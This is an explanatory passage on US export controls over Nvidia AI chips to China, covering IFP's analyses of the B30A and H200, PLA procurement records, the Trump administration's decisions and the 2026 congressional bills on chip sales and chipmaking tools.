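IFP proposed to hold Huawei back by tightening controls on what it needs to make chips. Its main target was lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. China can't buy the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines. The United States and its allies restrict most of those too, but according to IFP, most Chinese buyers could still get models such as the Dutch company ASML's NXT:1980, which is good enough to make Huawei's processors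 and advanced memory. IFP wanted to ban sales of all DUV immersion machines to anyone in China and tighten limits on other chipmaking tools.

Replacing the immersion lithography machines would take China a long time. Chinese companies were reportedly testing a prototype, but TSMC only began using such machines to make chips as advanced as SMIC's in 2018, 15 years after ASML sold its first commercial one. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), IFP wanted sellers to check more carefully that their customers were established American or allied companies.

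Epoch's figures support the focus on memory, which Epoch calls the main limit on Huawei's production. They also show that stockpiling can make such controls fail. Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, before the American controls took effect, and Huawei was still using them in 2026. A ban on new lithography machines would also leave China with the ones it already has, and would need the Dutch government to cooperate.

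Huawei is also looking for ways around the limits. It plans to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and to use this in Ascend chips from 2030. The export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers together.

None of this settles whether to sell the B30A, because Washington could tighten the controls on tools and still sell chips. Someone who accepts Nvidia's argument about software might want both.

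### What does China's military buy?

IFP's B30A report says little about the military. It quotes the US government's AI Action Plan, which says advanced compute enables "novel military capabilities", and warns that sales would help AI spread through China's security agencies. It gives no evidence of what the People's Liberation Army buys or how it would use a B30A. The July 2025 letter to Lutnick argued more directly that chip sales would help China's military.

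Huang disputes that sales would help China's military. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, quotes him as saying that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China doesn't need Nvidia to build its military. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China had enough domestic chips for all its military uses, "with millions to spare".

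The evidence that sales would help China's military comes mostly from the PLA's own purchasing documents. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 24 contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips it could identify in them. CSET found no public record of an order for a high-end Chinese AI chip. These purchases were probably legal, since the main chip controls did not yet exist.

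Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, also at CSET, later collected a much larger set of more than 9,000 AI-related PLA tenders (public requests for bids) from 2023 and 2024. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), they describe requests for systems to choose targets, track American ships and produce deepfakes. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. In some, the PLA sought American chips or Chinese models trained on them, and the researchers conclude that looser export controls would help the PLA. But they largely set aside the tenders for semiconductors, so the study doesn't show how common such requests were.

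McFaul and Bresnick give examples. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 banned H100s to run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. Another unit wanted a server with H20s for simulations. A third asked to rent supercomputer time and required a supplier that could provide Nvidia chips.

The largest count comes from WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which announced a study of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of the records named a specific chip. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 of them, the A800 (a version for China that was legal for about a year) in 70 and the H100 in 58. Some of the A100 records may date from before the ban in October 2022.

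WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, wrote that the PLA "has been acquiring" these chips. The Wire China, reporting on the same study, was more careful and noted that the records don't show whether controlled chips ever reached the military. In 2022, for example, Sitonholy won a contract worth about $117,000 to supply accelerators to a PLA cyber unit, but the records don't show that it delivered them. WireScreen itself found failed tenders and suppliers who couldn't get the goods.

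The documents show that the PLA kept asking for American chips for years, including after it became illegal to sell them to China. That contradicts any suggestion that the PLA avoids American chips, but doesn't show that it depends on them. The spokesperson's claim of "millions to spare" is hard to believe when Huawei can't fill its orders, but the PLA needs few chips by comparison, and Beijing could give it priority. Bresnick, who favours strict controls, accepts that some military uses of AI, particularly image recognition, don't need advanced chips.

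### A few chips or a large cluster

The quantities in the tenders are far smaller than the sales IFP was worried about. Its "conservative" case involved about 2.3 million B30As, while the laboratory wanted 16 H100s. The largest contract in WireScreen's announcement was a $55 million cluster of 474 servers for the National University of Defense Technology, which would be about 3,800 chips at eight per server. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo made a similar point, telling Tom's Hardware that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than the tenders show.

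But Rizzo's figure also suggests that B30As could matter most through the models that Chinese AI companies train. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would build the clusters of 100,000 chips, and the PLA already uses their models. McFaul and Bresnick found tenders for DeepSeek models to control groups of unmanned vehicles, practise cyberattacks and support "psychological attack" systems. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips. If more chips lead to better models, the PLA would get better models without buying any B30As itself.

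Nobody has measured how large that benefit would be. The tenders show that PLA units want these models, but not whether the systems work or how much a stronger model would improve them. If most of its projects are small experiments, the PLA may also get less out of a frontier model than the model's developer does.

The evidence on direct purchases suggests that one possible compromise, selling the chips only to civilian companies and checking who ends up with them, would be difficult. None of the seven suppliers in CSET's 2020 contracts was on the US government's lists of restricted companies. The US put Sitonholy on a sanctions list only in 2024, two years after it won its contract. WireScreen counted 374 companies in the supply network, including firms with one employee and others that had switched from trading food to selling AI chips. It also found the PLA's logistics force buying computing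 time from a commercial provider, which leaves no shipment for an inspector to trace.

Checks might still stop the PLA from building a very large cluster of its own, since thousands of servers are hard to hide. But they wouldn't stop the PLA from using models that Chinese companies train on the chips. A company like Alibaba could pass every inspection, keep all its B30As in its own data centres and publish a model that any PLA unit could download.

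## What did the Trump administration decide, and what followed?

In November 2025 the Trump administration refused to let Nvidia sell the B30A to China. A month later it approved the H200, the best chip of the older Hopper generation. Nvidia sold few H200s in China, and by December 2026 Congress was preparing to write a temporary ban on Blackwell sales into law.

### The refusal of the B30A

President Trump raised expectations of a sale shortly before he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October 2025. He called Blackwell a "super-duper" chip and said he might discuss it with Xi. Afterwards he said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips but not Blackwell, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). On 1 November the two governments announced a one-year trade truce, in which China suspended retaliatory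 measures, including its limits on rare earths, and the United States eased tariffs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* (2025) welcomed the outcome and noted that the truce contained no concession on advanced AI hardware.

Trump ruled out a sale in an interview with *60 Minutes* broadcast on 2 November. He said of the most advanced chips, "we will not let anybody have them other than the ...". Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials had reportedly opposed selling Blackwells. On 6 November The Information reported that the White House had told other agencies it would not allow sales of the B30A. Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers and was changing the design in the hope that the administration would reconsider, according to Business Recorder's *US to block Nvidia’s sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025).

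The Institute for Progress (IFP) had published its report five days before the summit, and journalists quoted it widely, but that doesn't show that the report influenced the decision. Trump said he wanted to keep the most advanced chips in American hands, which was a narrower concern than IFP's worry about the total computing power China could buy. His reason doesn't rule out selling China large numbers of older chips, and as a case for withholding any given chip, it weakens as Nvidia releases better ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that Blackwells might go on sale to China in 12 to 24 months, once they were no longer the most advanced chips.

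### The GAIN AI Act

While refusing to approve the B30A, the White House was also trying to stop Congress from limiting its power to approve other chips. In October 2025 the Senate had passed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to fill outstanding American orders before exporting advanced chips to China, and barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Its sponsor, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, presented it as an "American first" measure.

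The bill addressed IFP's concern that selling chips to China would leave fewer for American buyers. While those buyers were waiting for chips, it would have worked much like a ban. If supply caught up with demand, it would have allowed sales that IFP still considered dangerous, because the American lead shrinks mostly because China gains chips, not because American buyers lose them.

White House officials urged members of Congress to reject the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Nvidia also lobbied against it, and lawmakers left it out of the defence bill in early December, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). The president therefore remained free to decide which chips China could buy.

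### IFP's case against the H200

The next decision was about the H200, a chip from Nvidia's older Hopper generation. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), published on 7 December by the same four people who wrote IFP's B30A report, argued that Hopper chips were still very useful. Eighteen of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters ran mainly on them. The H200 had about 32% more processing performance than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth, and Huawei did not plan to match it until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

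IFP estimated that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, compared with 20% more for B30As. A B300 server does as much 8-bit arithmetic as 2.25 H200 servers. Going by cloud rental prices, each H200 server costs about 55% as much, and it draws about 68% as much power. With the same cost shares for servers, networking and energy as in the B30A estimate, the total is:

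(2.25 × 0.55 × 0.71) + (2.25 × 0.19) + (2.25 × 0.68 × 0.10) = 0.88 + 0.43 + 0.15 = 1.46

For running models, IFP's estimates ranged from rough parity to a fivefold advantage for Blackwell per dollar. Nvidia advertised a thirtyfold advantage over the H200. IFP reduced it in three steps:

- It divided by 2, because Nvidia had compared Blackwell's 4-bit speed with the H200's 8-bit speed.
- It divided by 3.5, because Nvidia's test linked the H200s in small groups, which slowed them down.
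- It divided by 2.5, because Blackwells cost more.

That leaves Blackwell only 1.7 times better. The second step is the most doubtful because it assumes that Chinese engineers could link many more H200s at full speed than the eight that Nvidia's current products support. If they couldn't, industry experts told the Institute for Progress (IFP), Blackwell would be 2.5 to five times better on typical large "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the model at each step. For a company running such models, parity is therefore the optimistic end of IFP's range.

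### Why the lead became a range

IFP's B30A report estimated the American lead without exports or smuggling at 31 times. Its H200 report gave a range of 21 to 49 times, depending on how many bits AI companies use to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less accurate. Hopper chips and Huawei's Ascends can use formats as short as 8 bits (FP8). Blackwells can also use a 4-bit format, FP4, in which a B300 performs three times as many operations per second as in FP8.

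Total processing performance (TPP) counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one, so FP4 raises a B300's score by a factor of 1.5. In late 2025, AI companies were still making little use of FP4's extra speed. Without FP4, the 31-fold lead shrinks to about 21-fold (31 ÷ 1.5).

If companies learned to use FP4 for everything, chips that support it would do three times as much work. IFP counted 70% of American compute as able to benefit, mostly Nvidia's chips plus about half of Google's. The lead would then be 21 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 3), or about 50, which matches IFP's 49 apart from rounding.

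| American lead in chips made in 2026 | FP4 not used | FP4 fully used |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 21x | 49x |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, lowest Chinese demand | 4.0x | 6.7x |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, highest Chinese demand | 1.3x | 2.1x |

These figures come from the main text of IFP's report, but the summary gives the lowest as 1.2. The main text also says the range from 4.0 to 1.3 assumes American companies are using FP4. This must be a mistake, because using FP4 increases their lead over a country with few Blackwells.

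IFP called these results "moderately more favorable" to the United States than B30A sales. The size of the difference depends almost entirely on FP4, which the B30A supports. In the same units, IFP's "conservative" B30A sales would leave an American lead of about 3.7 times without FP4, only slightly below the 4.0 for the H200. With FP4 fully in use, the lead would be about 3.4 times, half the 6.7 for the H200. The case for treating the H200 as the safer export therefore rests largely on a feature that few companies were using when the government made its decision.

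### The H200 approval

The next day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. He said the sales would support American jobs and protect national security. He excluded Blackwell, which American customers were already moving to, and its successor, Rubin, which they would soon have. This was consistent with his reason for refusing the B30A, since China would still not get the best chips.

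Trump called the 25% payment a tariff, according to ABC News. That could avoid one objection to the earlier H20 deal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports. The chips would have to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the change into its rules. It had previously presumed that it would deny licences for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. It would now consider applications case by case, subject to conditions on security and on supply to American buyers. The rule also capped shipments to China at half the volume of the same chip sold to American customers. Senator Jim Banks's office said the rule had adopted the core principles of his GAIN AI Act.

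The cap makes IFP's scenarios of unlimited sales less relevant, but it could still allow large sales to China, because it is set at half of what American companies buy and rises as they buy more.

### Beijing's response and the few chips sold

IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 in large numbers, since China had no rival chip and had not restricted imports of it. The companies reportedly ordered more than two million, but Beijing resisted the purchases, and by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200s in China under the new policy.

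Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If these were all H200s at around $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to about 21,000 B300s. IFP's "conservative" scenario for the B30A involved more than 50 times as much computing power, and its smuggling estimate about 13 times as much. A 25% share of the sales would give the US government about $600 million.

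The sales soon stopped. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The Chinese government had never welcomed the purchases, and political opinion in Washington had just turned against Nvidia, so either could have contributed.

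### The scandal and the remote-access rule

The US government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, of helping China obtain restricted chips.

The case gave critics of the export policy a much larger audience. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said there was "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting China's access, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Lawmakers also criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the government's oversight of Nvidia's exports.

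The administration then closed a large gap in its rules. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS required licences from 19 November for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Reuters reported that some Chinese developers had been trying to rent more capacity abroad before the rules tightened.

The rule could matter more than the halt in H200 sales if the government enforces it well. ChinaTalk estimated that chips rented abroad were China's largest source of compute in early 2026, equivalent to about a million H100s. The $2.4 billion of Hopper sales would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s.

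### Huang before the Senate

On 3 December Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as Mollman and Feldman reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had complied with the rules and was strengthening its safeguards.

Huang's admission made it harder to dismiss smuggling as an invention of Nvidia's critics, but it didn't establish how much smuggling there is. Nvidia had previously called it "a drop in the bucket", and a company can comply with the rules while its customers' customers break them.

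Senators from both parties were hostile. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of risking national security for profit and asked "why our government let him do that", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December.

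### Three bills in the defence package

Shortly before the hearing, Scott agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval that congressional leaders needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The three would work as follows:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips and would also cover remote access to chips in overseas data centres.
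- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department make companies keep track of advanced AI chips after export, either by locating the chips or by checking stocks.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Their governments would have 150 days to align their own controls.

Senator Jim Banks, who also sponsored the AI Overwatch Act, had got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) described it as codifying Trump's own restrictions. That made it harder for the White House to oppose than the GAIN AI Act, although it would take away some of the same discretion. Beijing denounced the plan that month as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global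 supply chains*, 2026).

Nvidia's position had apparently changed as well. At the hearing, Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. That week Nvidia had announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install software that can track the chips for government audits. The software would do part of what the Chip Security Act requires.

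The AI Overwatch Act comes closest to IFP's original demand. It would presumably cover the B30A, though that depends on where the final text sets the technical limit. If it became law in December 2026, the ban would last until at least June 2028, well after the date by which Bessent had suggested Blackwells might be sold. But the Act would leave the H200 under case-by-case licensing unless Congress blocked individual licences, so it would not by itself prevent the large Hopper sales that IFP warned about in its second report.

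The MATCH Act follows IFP's other recommendation, to hold back Huawei by restricting the machines that make its chips. Negotiators had already softened the bill. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the softened version would let them do so with American permission. China could therefore keep using its existing machines longer if Washington agreed.

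On 4 December the bills were still not law. Congressional leaders planned to release the text of the defence bill within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it, and Trump would have to sign it.
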